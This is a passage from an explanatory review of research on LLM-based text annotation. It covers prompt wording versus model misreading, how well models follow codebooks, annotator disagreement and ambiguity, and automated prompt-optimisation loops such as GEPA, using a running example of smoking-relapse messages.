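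*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that could run on the researchers' own computer. Each model filled in 185 fields for each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b, was more accurate on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%) than on free text (80.0%) and fields with a fixed set of categories (77.3%). When the researchers revised the prompt to name the seven most clinically important fields, mean accuracy rose only from 87.0% to 88.8%. They concluded that the errors reflected the model's limitations rather than gaps in the instructions.

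The revised prompt identified the fields that mattered, but that doesn't help if the model can't work out what belongs in them. Many of the errors involved matching a report's terms to the permitted ones, and the scoring required an exact match apart from capitals, spacing and punctuation. If the model wrote a reasonable synonym, a list of permitted terms with definitions might have fixed the error. Even after this test, it is therefore still quite possible that the prompt's wording was at fault.

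A research assistant reached 98.4% on the same task, so the reports nearly always contained the answer. But the assistant may have known conventions that the prompt left out, so the prompt could still have been inadequate. The researchers couldn't send the reports to outside servers because of privacy rules, and they tried no model larger than gpt-oss:20b. To tell a faulty prompt from model misreading, they could have rewritten the definitions of the fields the model got wrong and tested them on new reports, and also run the old prompt with a larger model on a more powerful local machine.

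The gain is also uncertain. The same model scored 86.0% in the study's main comparison and 87.0% with the ordinary prompt in the follow-up, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) provides better evidence that prompting has limits. Nine models judged whether posts from five datasets were toxic or hateful, at first given only the name of the category. When a model got a post wrong, adding a definition, examples or an automatically optimised prompt corrected the answer only 34.8% of the time, and only 20.8% of the time if the model had been more than 90% confident. These revisions tested much more than emphasis because they supplied the actual definition and examples.

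Some of the persistent errors may not have come from models misreading the text. The study counted any mismatch with the dataset's label as an error, and one definition of hate speech borrowed from a different dataset scored slightly higher (82.6%) than the datasets' own definitions (82.0%). Casanova and colleagues suggest that the labels may sometimes fit another definition better than the official one. Other errors involved one-word gaming messages such as "noob", which might be an insult or a friendly joke depending on the surrounding conversation.

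The evidence that the model misread the text is strongest when a newcomer can label the text correctly from the prompt alone, the model wrongly answers a direct question about the text, and a stronger model labels it correctly with the same prompt. Few published error analyses include all three checks.

### Following the definition

A model may understand the text and still ignore the codebook. Suppose the smoking team names its label "relapse" and defines it as any smoking, even one puff. A model that relies on the everyday meaning may answer no for the two puffs, because the writer hasn't gone back to regular smoking. The prompt already contains the correct definition, even though the error looks like a wording failure.

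In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith designed seven tests for whether a model follows a codebook. Four need no human labels. These check whether the model returns only labels from the codebook, can match a copied definition to its label, labels the codebook's examples correctly, and gives the same answers when the entries change order.

The fifth test adds a pointless exception to the codebook, saying that a category doesn't apply if the text discusses an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the text. The model should drop the label only when both additions are present. It has to answer correctly with both, with either one and with neither, so it can't pass by always ignoring the exception. One of the last two tests replaces the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and the other swaps the names so that each is attached to a different definition.

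Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, two small open models, did poorly on the elephant test and got worse when the names changed. The outputs showed similar shortcuts. Mistral-7B labelled a sentence about education funding "welfare", although the codebook excluded education from that category. It also labelled a demonstration a "rally" when that word appeared in the first sentence of the report.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tried ten different swaps on each of three political datasets. On average, Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions on only 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and kept the original label on 21% to 56%. Swapping is an extreme test, though, because a person who read that "protest" now meant a riot might suspect a typing error. The result shows that familiar names strongly influence the model's labels, but a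 model can fail this test and still use ordinary definitions.

Other studies suggest that definitions do help, though by very different amounts. He et al. raised average F1 from 0.46 with label names alone to 0.63 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) found that adding expert definitions moved a model's ratings of political sentences only slightly towards the definitions. The smoking team could avoid some of the problem by renaming its label "any smoking", so that the name matches the definition.

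Halterman and Keith tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Mishra and colleagues' main models were of similar size. The strongest models of late 2026 may follow codebooks much better, so a team should run these tests on its own model before relying on the old results. But newer models still misread texts. GPT-5.2 overlooked negations in the multiple sclerosis notes. When GPT-5.1 answered only once, it misclassified a protein-staining pattern in 13% of Huang and colleagues' reports on a rare bone cancer. Having it review its own answers repeatedly cut this to 7%.

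### Repairing a misreading

Switching to a stronger model is usually the easiest remedy if privacy and cost allow it, but size alone is a poor way to choose one. In Casanova and colleagues' study, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 44% of its initial errors when given more information, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected 31%. However, Mistral also changed many correct answers to wrong ones when given the wrong definition. The team should therefore compare models on its own development set.

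Splitting the task into smaller steps can help when a model has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion. For the bet, the prompt could have the model first state what the message implies about the writer's own smoking and then give the label. For tumour stages, the model could copy out the size, and an ordinary program could compare it with 5 cm.

Simply telling a model to reason step by step may do little. In He and colleagues' study, it brought no improvement on the main set of political texts. An older system that worked through a hand-written series of decisions scored 0.82, while the best prompting method scored 0.63. The systems differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that having people choose the steps helps.

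If the model lacks information, the prompt can supply earlier messages, a glossary or a reference text. The Brazilian team could have kept each note separate and dated, which would have made it easier to tell an old condition from a current one. But extra material can also make a model perform worse. When Lee and colleagues gave a medical model called Med42 staging rules drawn from the official manual, its average F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but the same method lowered Mixtral's from 0.81 to 0.78.

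Labelled examples similar to the text in question can help a lot. In Mishra and colleagues' study, they raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the reports from Pakistan from 0.55 to 0.77. However, taking the most common label among those examples, without a language model, achieved most of the improvement. The model may therefore have improved more by copying the examples' labels than by reading the text better, and it could copy wrong labels just as easily.

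Fine-tuning, or training the model further on labelled texts, often produces the largest gains. *Codebook LLMs* fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 21,000 examples, raising its F1 on the reports from Pakistan from 0.53 to 0.82. On American protest reports, the score rose only from 0.65 to 0.72. For the quit-smoking messages, Rahman and colleagues raised Llama-3 8B's average F1 from 0.38 to 0.80 on a corrected test set with fewer off-topic messages. Part of that gain probably came from the model learning which labels take priority over others, which the written definitions had left out.

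Fine-tuning may also make a model harder to redirect. After fine-tuning, Mishra and colleagues' models kept the original labels more often in all six combinations of model and dataset, but followed reassigned definitions reliably more often in only one. If the smoking team trained a model before deciding that vaping counts, adding the new rule to the prompt might not be enough, and the team would then have to correct the affected labels and retrain the model.

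Some texts should go to people, but a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which ones. In Casanova and colleagues' tests, average confidence stayed at 85% or higher even when the researchers supplied the wrong definition. Unstable answers are a more useful signal. When Huang and colleagues' model kept reviewing its own work, its answers settled for 193 of the 217 bowel cancer reports but kept switching between values for the other 24. It would be sensible for a pathologist to read those 24, although a stable answer can still be wrong, as it was for the tumour in the ascending colon.

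Having people check whole categories of questions can defeat the purpose of using a model. Li and colleagues recommend that software check the dates and numbers in the ultrasound reports and that people verify the fields that need interpretation. But those fields, which are fixed-category or free-text, made up 176 of the 185 fields, so people would have to check nearly everything unless the team could narrow the list to the fields where the model fails.

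## Texts that support more than one label

Good prompts, correct labels and capable models still leave ambiguous cases such as "Slipped again, ugh", where yes and no are both defensible.

### Missing evidence and blurred borders

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons why an item may have no single right label. The text may give too little context, as in "Slipped again, ugh", or the concept may be poorly defined. For example, if the smoking team also rated each message's craving from 0 (none) to 3 (overwhelming), careful readers could give "I could murder a cigarette" a 2 or a 3, even though it plainly expresses a craving.

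Both messages are ambiguous, but they need different remedies. The writer who slipped might mention a cigarette in the next message, which would settle the label. More context would help less with the craving score, because the readers already agree on what the writer feels and differ only on where "strong" ends and "overwhelming" begins.

A sharper definition can narrow that difference, but it can also make the labels miss part of the concept. If the team scored craving by counting the word "crave", every labeller would agree, but "I could murder a cigarette" would score 0. Nakamura and colleagues argue that any codebook faithful to its concept leaves some judgement to the reader, and that some texts need much more judgement than others.

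To find those texts, a team can have several people label each one and measure how evenly they split. A common measure is normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p log p / log n,

where p is the share of people who chose each label and n is the number of possible labels. For a yes-or-no question, H is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.47 if one person in ten dissents, and 1 if people split evenly.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, applied this measure to four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. They tested three models with three prompts each. Entropy was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model matched a given annotator. Part of this is automatic, because any answer to an evenly split yes-or-no question matches only half the annotators. Entropy also can't show why people disagree, because careless labelling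 raises it too.

### Judging the reasons behind the labels

A label alone rarely shows whether the person who gave it had a good reason. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, the researchers struggled to assess their annotators' labels because they didn't know which words the annotators had focused on. The researchers suggest having annotators mark the expression each label is based on.

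In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 items for natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a short text. They wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons for each item, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as valid variation if at least one person who had given it still stood by their reason, and as an error otherwise.

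One text put the price of newspaper preprints at "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and annotators had to judge the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two of them chose "undetermined" because the text gives no upper limit, and both stood by this. One chose "true" but later rejected the reason, as did everyone else. The fourth chose "false" because the text mentions cents, not $5. This annotator later rejected that reason, so "false" counted as an error, even though two of the other three had accepted the reason.

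Across all the items, annotators stood by 89% of their reasons. Dropping the rest raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after admitted errors were removed. Ordinary texts would probably show less of it, because the researchers drew their items from texts on which annotators had already disagreed. The method can also misjudge reasons, since an annotator who misunderstood a text may misunderstand it again a month later, and one with a good reason may drop it after reading a more persuasive one.

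The smoking team could use the same procedure on "Slipped again, ugh." Suppose one labeller answers yes because "slipped" usually means smoking in this group, and another answers no because the writer never mentions smoking. If both stand by their answers after reading each other's reasons, the message is probably ambiguous. If the first labeller had instead answered yes because they misread the message as "Smoked again", they would withdraw that answer.

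Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turned the same data into a statistical model of labelling. In its basic form, an annotator's tendency to give the right label is

Y* = μ + β + ρ + σ,

where μ stands for the item's true label, β for how difficult the item is, ρ for the annotator's lasting habits and σ for passing lapses such as tiredness. For tasks where people hold different standards, the researchers replace μ with μ + δ, and δ is the annotator's own departure from the shared interpretation.

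The odds that an annotator disagreed with the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. Yet annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, which fits the idea that many of the disagreements were valid. Both results are partly circular, though, because the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the same annotations.

Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth, based on how annotators judge one another's reasons. If the item mostly determines whether annotators accept a reason, some texts are hard and a single answer is a reasonable goal. If acceptance depends mostly on who wrote the reason and who is judging it, annotators are applying different standards.

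Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators each spent about 41 hours giving and judging reasons for labels on 500 items, so researchers have tried using models instead. When GPT-4 scored the human reasons, 46 of the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious were errors, compared with 47 for a ranking based on the other annotators' judgements and about 15 for a random one. Over the full ranking, GPT-4 did clearly worse than the annotators.

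*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had four open models write the reasons as well. The models were free to decline, but they defended all three labels on nearly every item. A plausible reason from a model is therefore weak evidence that a label is defensible. The models then scored the reasons. The smaller models' rankings of likely errors were mostly close to random, and the larger models' rankings were much worse than the human annotators'. Small classifiers trained without the labels that the models rejected got higher F1 scores than classifiers trained on the original labels, but their predictions generally came no closer to the spread of human opinion.

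Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, found that pooling several models' labels could produce a mix similar to people's, but that the models disagreed with each other in different ways than people did. Models may therefore disagree about a text that people agree on.

### Dividing errors between the task and the model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a cheaper approach. They give the model's task to new annotators and use their error rate to estimate how much of the model's error comes from the task itself. They tried this on four educational tasks with ordered labels:

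- sorting learning objectives into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills
- classifying a tutor's moves in maths dialogues (four levels)
- rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said (three levels)
- rating the grammar of sentences by second-language learners (four levels)

The researchers took 150 labelled items from each task, with equal numbers at each level. Two education graduate students who had not helped make the reference labels received the model's instructions and codebooks. They worked independently on 40 items per task, in two batches of 20 with no time limit. The main results use 20 items per task.

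A boundary error is an answer one step away from the reference label, and a conceptual error is two or more steps away. If the reference craving score is 3, then 2 is a boundary error, while 1 and 0 are conceptual errors. The distinction is useful because larger errors usually distort later analysis more.

For each type of error, let h be the human annotators' error rate and m the model's. Xu and colleagues estimate the part of the model's error that comes from the task as

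T = h·m / (h + m).

They attribute the rest, m − T, to the model. If people make boundary errors on 10% of items and the model on 30%, T is 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.4, or 7.5%, which leaves 22.5% for the model.

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, giving each only the codebook. They then tried adding examples, choosing especially difficult examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning, taking the most common of five answers, and having software optimise the prompt using 100 to 300 labelled items. GPT-5 was more accurate on all four tasks, but T differed by less than one percentage point between the two models on each task and barely changed between prompts. They concluded that better models and prompts reduce the model's own errors but not those inherent in the task. They suggest using a small model and a plain prompt to estimate the best score any model could reach.

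But the formula itself produces much of this stability, as a few invented error rates show.

| Human error (h) | Model error (m) | Task's share (T) | Model's share (m − T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 4.3% | 25.7% |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| 5% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The human error rate, h, stays fixed in every comparison because the annotators label the items only once. When h is 5%, cutting the model's error from 30% to 20% lowers T by only 0.3 percentage points. Under the formula, 97% of the improvement counts as the model's, whatever caused it. When h is 20%, the same cut lowers T by two points, so the stability Xu and colleagues report follows partly from the method but isn't guaranteed by it.

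T is also a poor estimate of the best possible score. In the first row, 4.3% of items appear to be impossible for any model to get right. If a later model gets only 2% wrong, T falls to 1.4%, which means most of those errors were avoidable.

The last row shows another problem. When the annotators and the model have equal error rates, T is always half the model's error, whether or not they get the same items wrong. Suppose each gets four of 20 items wrong, so T is 10%. If they are the same four items, something about those items probably caused all the errors. If they are eight different items, there is little reason to blame the task for any of the model's errors.

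Comparing the errors item by item would be more informative. If two unrelated sets of errors each covered 20% of the items, they would overlap on about 4% of them, so a much larger overlap would suggest a common cause. Someone would still have to read the overlapping items, because a wrong reference label or an unclear codebook can make both the annotators and the model look wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on reliable reference labels.

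The sample is also very small. An annotator who makes two errors on 20 items could have a true error rate from about 1% to 32%. The researchers found similar patterns with 30 and 40 items, but these samples overlap.

The distinction between boundary and conceptual errors has better support. After labelling, the two annotators separately ranked the tasks by how clear the boundaries and concepts had felt. Their rankings matched each other and also matched the errors they had made. Models also did worse on tasks where people made more conceptual errors. Optimising the prompt with 200 labelled examples helped substantially on the task about teachers' replies, where people made mainly boundary errors, but did little for the tutoring task, where conceptual errors were more common.

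These comparisons cover only four tasks, and the number of levels in a scale affects the mix of errors. Someone guessing at random on a three-level scale would make twice as many boundary errors as conceptual ones. On a six-level scale, the ratio would be reversed.

### Ambiguity in psychiatric interviews

An expert can also judge each disagreement directly. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, studied psychiatrists' interviews with 101 people receiving cancer care. During each interview, the psychiatrist rated up to 39 items, such as symptoms of distress, from 0 to 3. Three models then rated the same items from the transcripts. The researchers counted a score of 2 or more as clinically significant and reviewed every case in which a model and the psychiatrist disagreed about whether an item reached that score.

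One psychiatrist, who did not know which model had produced each rating, read the transcript, both ratings and the model's explanation. The psychiatrist marked a mismatch as ambiguous if the transcript gave too little evidence or conflicting evidence, and as a definite error otherwise.

| Model | Mismatches | Ambiguous | Model definitely too high | Model definitely too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
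| GPT-4o | 248 | 97 (39%) | 73 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 301 | 88 (29%) | 145 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 355 | 118 (33%) | 141 | 96 |

A second reviewer independently classified 150 of the mismatches as ambiguous cases or definite errors, and kappa between the two reviewers was 0.82. This is good evidence that experts can recognise ambiguous cases consistently. The most common definite error was misapplying the severity criteria, such as how often a symptom occurred or how much it affected the patient's life.

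None of the categories covered a wrong rating by the original psychiatrist, so any such mistake would have been counted as ambiguous or as the model's error. Another psychiatrist rerated 30 interviews and agreed closely with the original ratings. These mistakes were therefore probably uncommon overall, but they could still be concentrated among the mismatches.

Some of the ambiguity arose because the models had only the transcripts, while the original psychiatrists could also see the patient's face and hear the tone of voice. A psychiatrist in the room could tell that "I'm sleeping fine" was obviously untrue, even if the words were ambiguous in the transcript. The psychiatrist's rating may then be right even though no reader of the transcript could justify it.

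Whether a text supports more than one label depends on the labelling rule as well as the text. Kim and colleagues instructed the models to give a lower score when the evidence was unclear. Yet in 219 of the 303 ambiguous mismatches, the model rated the symptom as significant and the psychiatrist did not. If the evidence really was unclear, the lower score was correct under the instruction, and the models arguably made an error by not following it.

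### Recording more than one answer

The simplest remedy for missing evidence is an "unclear" label. A support chatbot that gets "unclear" for "Slipped again, ugh" could ask the writer what happened instead of guessing. The team should define the label narrowly, for messages where the text and the rule leave both answers open, or labellers may use it to avoid hard decisions. Both people and the model need the option, because otherwise every "unclear" from one creates a disagreement with the other.

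Labellers can also select every label they find reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explain why this can change a model's score. They describe the answers people give when they must choose one label as

O = F(Eθ),

where θ is the mix of views that people hold, E accounts for lapses of attention, and F describes how people choose when they find more than one label reasonable.

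Suppose 60% of labellers think "yes" is the only reasonable label for a message, 40% think "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, and nobody answers by mistake. If the 40% choose "yes" four times out of five, 92% of all answers will be "yes". If they choose it one time in five, only 68% will be, even though the labellers' views on which labels are reasonable are the same. A model that also treats both labels as reasonable but tends to choose "no" will look wrong, although its reading of the message matches that of 40% of the labellers.

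This can lead a team to pick the wrong model. On a dataset of toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues found that the model picked by the usual forced-choice check performed 34% worse than the one picked by their own method. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 tasks and nine models and reports differences of up to 31%.

If the team keeps single labels, there is a limit to how often even a perfect model can be expected to agree with them. Suppose 80 of 100 messages are clear and labellers split evenly on the other 20. A perfect model would match a randomly chosen labeller on only 90 of the 100, on average. If a prompt scores much higher than that against one particular labeller, it probably reflects that person's habits.

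A team can also include the ambiguity in its final result. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting bounds, using disagreement between models as a sign that a text is ambiguous. In the simplest version, a team with 100 clear relapses and 40 ambiguous messages among 1,000 would report a relapse rate between 10% and 14%. The bounds will be too narrow if the models all agree on a text that would divide people.

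### One stipulated rule or preserved disagreement

A team can remove much of the remaining disagreement by deciding that "slipped" always counts as smoking. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this the prescriptive approach. The descriptive approach instead asks annotators for their own views and keeps the differences.

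They tested both on 200 Twitter posts, with three groups of 20 annotators. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and kappa was 0.20. Another applied detailed guidelines, and kappa was 0.78. The third got only a short definition of hate speech, which did not produce a shared standard, and kappa was 0.15. The higher kappa with detailed guidelines shows only that people could apply them consistently, not that the guidelines were good.

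The case for one rule is strongest when somebody has to act on the label. A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and its users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts alike. A written rule also gives people something to challenge, which they can't do with a labeller's private standard. And when everyone is supposed to follow the same rule, each disagreement points to a mistake or a gap in the guidelines. But whoever writes the rule chooses whose view prevails.

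*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues against assuming that every item has one true label, because people can disagree for good reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) goes further and treats preserving disagreement as a goal in itself. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbots' replies. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain errors. Taking a majority vote on such examples discards the minority's view.

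Models trained or tested on merged labels might agree more with some groups of people than with others. Brown and colleagues found little sign of this in their four datasets. Models were at most about five percentage points more likely to agree with one demographic group than another. However, the study used very broad categories, such as white and non-white, and a single label leaves out minority views regardless of who holds them.

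Preserving disagreement is expensive because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, a representative range of views may require dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. They mention one study that recruited 641 people to label 15 texts. When there is no agreed answer, it is also harder to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, unless annotators give reasons, as they did in *VariErr NLI*.

The choice should depend on what the label is meant to measure. Whether someone smoked last night is a fact about that person, so if seven labellers out of ten think they did, the split reflects missing evidence, and the team can reasonably set a rule or use "unclear". Whether a reply in the support group feels judgemental depends on its readers, so the same split shows that readers react differently, and a rule that forced everyone to answer yes would lose that information.

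A team can sometimes do both. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* compares this to a court that issues one binding ruling and records the dissenting opinions. The smoking team could give its chatbot a single label for each message and store every labeller's original answer and reason. If the team later changes the rule for "slipped", it can find the affected messages and work out new labels. This would be much harder if it had kept only the majority vote.

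## Letting a model find the fault and rewrite the prompt

Reading disagreements by hand is slow, so researchers have built methods in which a model does it. One model labels the texts, then a second model, or often the same one, reads the errors and rewrites the prompt. In one test in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, a round of revision with GPT-5 took about ten minutes and cost $1.73. But these methods skip a step of manual review, in which a person first decides whether the prompt is at fault.

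### The automated loop

Most of these methods follow roughly the same steps:

```
prompt = first draft
repeat until the score stops rising or the budget runs out:
    label a batch of development messages with the prompt
    errors = messages where the model's label differs from the reference
    critique = ask a model what is wrong with the prompt, given the errors
    candidates = ask a model for revised prompts that answer the critique
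    score the candidates on other development messages
    if the best candidate scores higher than the prompt:
        prompt = best candidate
return prompt
```

Suppose the smoking team starts with "Has the writer smoked a cigarette since quitting?" The model answers no to "Had two puffs last night" and "Took a drag off Dave's", but both reference labels are yes. Given these errors, a model would probably criticise the prompt for covering only whole cigarettes and suggest "any smoking, even one puff". If the new version scores higher on the other messages, it replaces the old one. This is the same repair the team made by hand, but nobody had to read the messages. The team still needs its held-out set for the final test.

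### From textual gradients to GEPA

The best-known early version is ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model writes a criticism of the prompt, and an editor model revises the prompt accordingly. Pryzant and colleagues call the criticism a "textual gradient" because it plays the part of the gradient in neural network training, a set of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. After each round, ProTeGi keeps several of the best prompts and develops all of them, a strategy called beam search.

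Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, write the analogy out as

∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ) · (∂L/∂ŷ),

where θ is the prompt, ŷ the model's answer and L its evaluation. Nobody calculates any of these terms. For the last one, a model answers the question "How should this answer change to get a better evaluation?" For the whole product, it answers "How should the prompt change to produce that better answer?" A third request then applies the advice. Melcer and colleagues compared this with a single request for a better prompt. On only one of three reasoning tasks did the three-step version do significantly better, so the calculus seems to be mostly decoration.

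*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changed what the critic reads and which prompt it revises next. The critic gets the score, the model's reasoning and any written feedback, such as a human grader's explanation. GEPA tries a revised prompt on a separate scoring set only if it does better on the batch that produced the critique.

To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA records which prompts do best on each item in the scoring set. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every item, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those that do best on many items. A prompt that handles slang well can therefore be kept even if its average score is mediocre. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average.

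With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. TextGrad, a more general version of the textual-gradient idea, reached 59.1. In a separate comparison on four of the benchmarks with a smaller model, GEPA's way of choosing prompts gained 12.4 points, against 5.1 for the beam search that ProTeGi uses. The benchmarks covered tasks such as mathematics and answering questions from several documents, but none tested whether a prompt conveyed a research team's codebook.

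*Goldsmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to annotation. It starts with a short description of a concept and 15 examples labelled by experts. In each round, it collects the worst errors, and GPT-5.5 proposes new definitions. Goldsmith keeps a new definition only if it lowers the average error on the same 15 examples, regardless of how GPT-5.5 rates it. The definitions must state general rules and may not copy particular examples. In tests on naming entities, classifying relations and extracting medical events, Goldsmith outperformed simple rewriting and three earlier prompt optimisers.

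### The four smoking messages in the loop

The loop works well for the two puffs because the prompt was at fault. But it treats every other disagreement as the prompt's fault too, because the critic must explain what is wrong with the prompt and has no option to answer "nothing".

For example, the reference label for "Day 12, still haven't touched one" is a mistaken yes, and the model correctly answered no. The critic has to invent a reason for the yes, perhaps that someone who counts the days is still struggling. The revised prompt might then include "Answer yes if the writer is counting days since quitting."

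Whether this false rule survives depends on the other labels. If the scoring messages include six from people counting smoke-free days, all correctly labelled no, the rule gets all six wrong and the loop rejects it. A narrower rule, "Answer yes if the writer says they haven't touched one", may not apply to any of the scoring messages. It would then leave the score unchanged and could enter the prompt alongside a useful change, such as the one about puffs. When the team later labelled its full collection, the model would count every "haven't touched one" as a relapse.

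Scoring prompts against the labels can't reveal a mistake that the labellers made consistently. If most of Rahman and colleagues' assistants had wrongly labelled the "good morning" messages as "greetings", a prompt that taught the model to do the same would have scored higher than a correct one.

Very small sets are also risky. With 15 examples and one wrong label, a perfect definition has an error rate of 6.7%, while a definition with a false rule can reach zero. Goldsmith stops when every example passes or it runs out of attempts, so it would keep trying to improve on the perfect definition. In GEPA, a prompt that is the only one to match a wrong label in the scoring set stays available for further revision, because no other prompt can match or beat it on every example.

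When the model misreads a message, the critic patches the prompt. For "My brother bet I'd cave by Friday. He owes me ten bucks", it might add "If someone owes the writer money after a bet about smoking, answer no." This corrects the answer for that message without making the model better at interpreting bets. On "My sister bet I'd last a month. Now she owes me twenty dollars", the patched prompt leads to no, but the correct answer is yes because the sister lost only if the writer smoked.

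For "Slipped again, ugh", the loop would probably add a rule to the prompt that slipping means smoking, because the reference label is yes. The rule may be sensible, but it would rest on one labeller's guess about a question the team had never discussed.

The remaining errors probably become less useful for improving the prompt as the loop goes on. Rewording fixes many of the wording failures early, so wrong labels, misreadings and ambiguous cases make up more of what is left. This might help explain a result in *STEVE* (2026), a study of textual gradients. One round of feedback from failed cases improved prompts, but many rounds on hard cases alone became unstable and performance fell. *STEVE* does not trace the decline to bad labels, though, and feedback from correctly handled cases also made prompts worse.

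### Experiments with wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues tested how wrong answers affect the loop. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its own prompts for expert science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs, the feedback compared the model's answers with false ones. For the science questions, for example, the researchers marked the next option in the list as correct.

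This caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks. The main comparisons used 30 runs of each version, enough for a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) but not enough to rule out a smaller one. The versions with a scoring step had only five runs each, which gave a 12% chance of detecting an effect that large. In one exploratory test, accuracy on the arithmetic task did fall when both the feedback and the scoring set contained false answers.

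The researchers think the loop mostly improved general habits, such as reasoning in steps or keeping answers short enough to finish. The loop can produce advice like this even from a false answer. Even after ten passes through the same 30 questions with false answers, the prompts did not lead the model to give those answers.

This is only mildly reassuring for labelling. A model can solve an arithmetic problem even if the answer key is wrong, but it has to learn from the codebook or the labels whether a team counts one puff as smoking, so wrong labels should do more harm there. The false answers in the experiment also followed no sensible rule, whereas labelling errors can follow one that a critic could easily put into words, such as filing "good morning" messages under "greetings". A better test would corrupt 5% or 10% of the labels in a codebook task, once at random and once according to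 a plausible misunderstanding, and measure the loss on clean labels.

The same study shows how a false rule can raise a score. In the liar puzzles, the right answer for a character is sometimes "unknown", but the model gave that answer far too often. In one run, a critic wrongly stated that a puzzle had a definite answer for every character. The loop turned this into a false instruction that the puzzles always have definite answers, and accuracy rose because "unknown" is rarely right. In the smoking data, where 90% of the reference labels are no, "If in doubt, answer no" could raise agreement in the same way while missing relapses the team wants to find.

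### Methods that look for the cause

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from this weakness in *GEPA-Curator*, which studies agents, or models that use tools to carry out tasks. In their example, an agent fails to buy something because the shop's purchase button is broken. An optimiser that attributes the failure to the prompt may teach the agent to avoid the button, even though it works the next day.

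They address this with a "curator", a model that reads the history of each task before the optimiser sees it. The curator can skip a task if the agent always succeeds, if the agent keeps failing for reasons outside the prompt, or if similar attempts have received inconsistent marks. It reconsiders skipped tasks on every pass through the data. For the remaining tasks, it can give the optimiser an earlier successful attempt to compare with the failure.

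When Claude Opus 5 revised the prompts, the agent's average success rate on four websites rose from 73.1% to 79.5% with GEPA and to 84.5% with the curator. The curator's largest gain over GEPA on any test was 20.7 points, and on one test the two tied. Part of the improvement comes from the successful examples, so the figures don't isolate the effect of skipping tasks.

The curator might well skip "Day 12, still haven't touched one" after several failed attempts to fix it. That would keep the false rule out of the prompt but leave the wrong label in the data. Looking for inconsistent marks wouldn't expose the label either, because comparing against a fixed reference label produces the same wrong mark every time.

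*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* looks for the cause of a whole group of errors. A model compares the largest group of mismatches with phrases it labelled correctly and describes how the two differ. It then rewrites the description as one rule with an exception and adds it to the guideline. If the score on the development set doesn't rise, the method discards the revision and stops.

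The development set was only ten medical abstracts. When GPT-5 labelled disease names in them, its largest group of errors was seven missed mentions of general disease types. Many of these were in lists of a patient's problems, so the model wrote a rule to label each item in such lists. With the rule, these misses fell from seven to one, and five errors of another kind disappeared. But the rule also created new false positives, including one in a sentence about a disorder that makes copper build up in the liver.

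After four rounds of labelling, the researchers tested the guideline on 100 other abstracts, and F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.76. Across three datasets and three models, the gains were between 0.01 and 0.03, and only Gemini's were significant on every dataset. Giving GPT-5 the original human guideline had helped far more, raising F1 on the disease names from 0.46 to 0.73.

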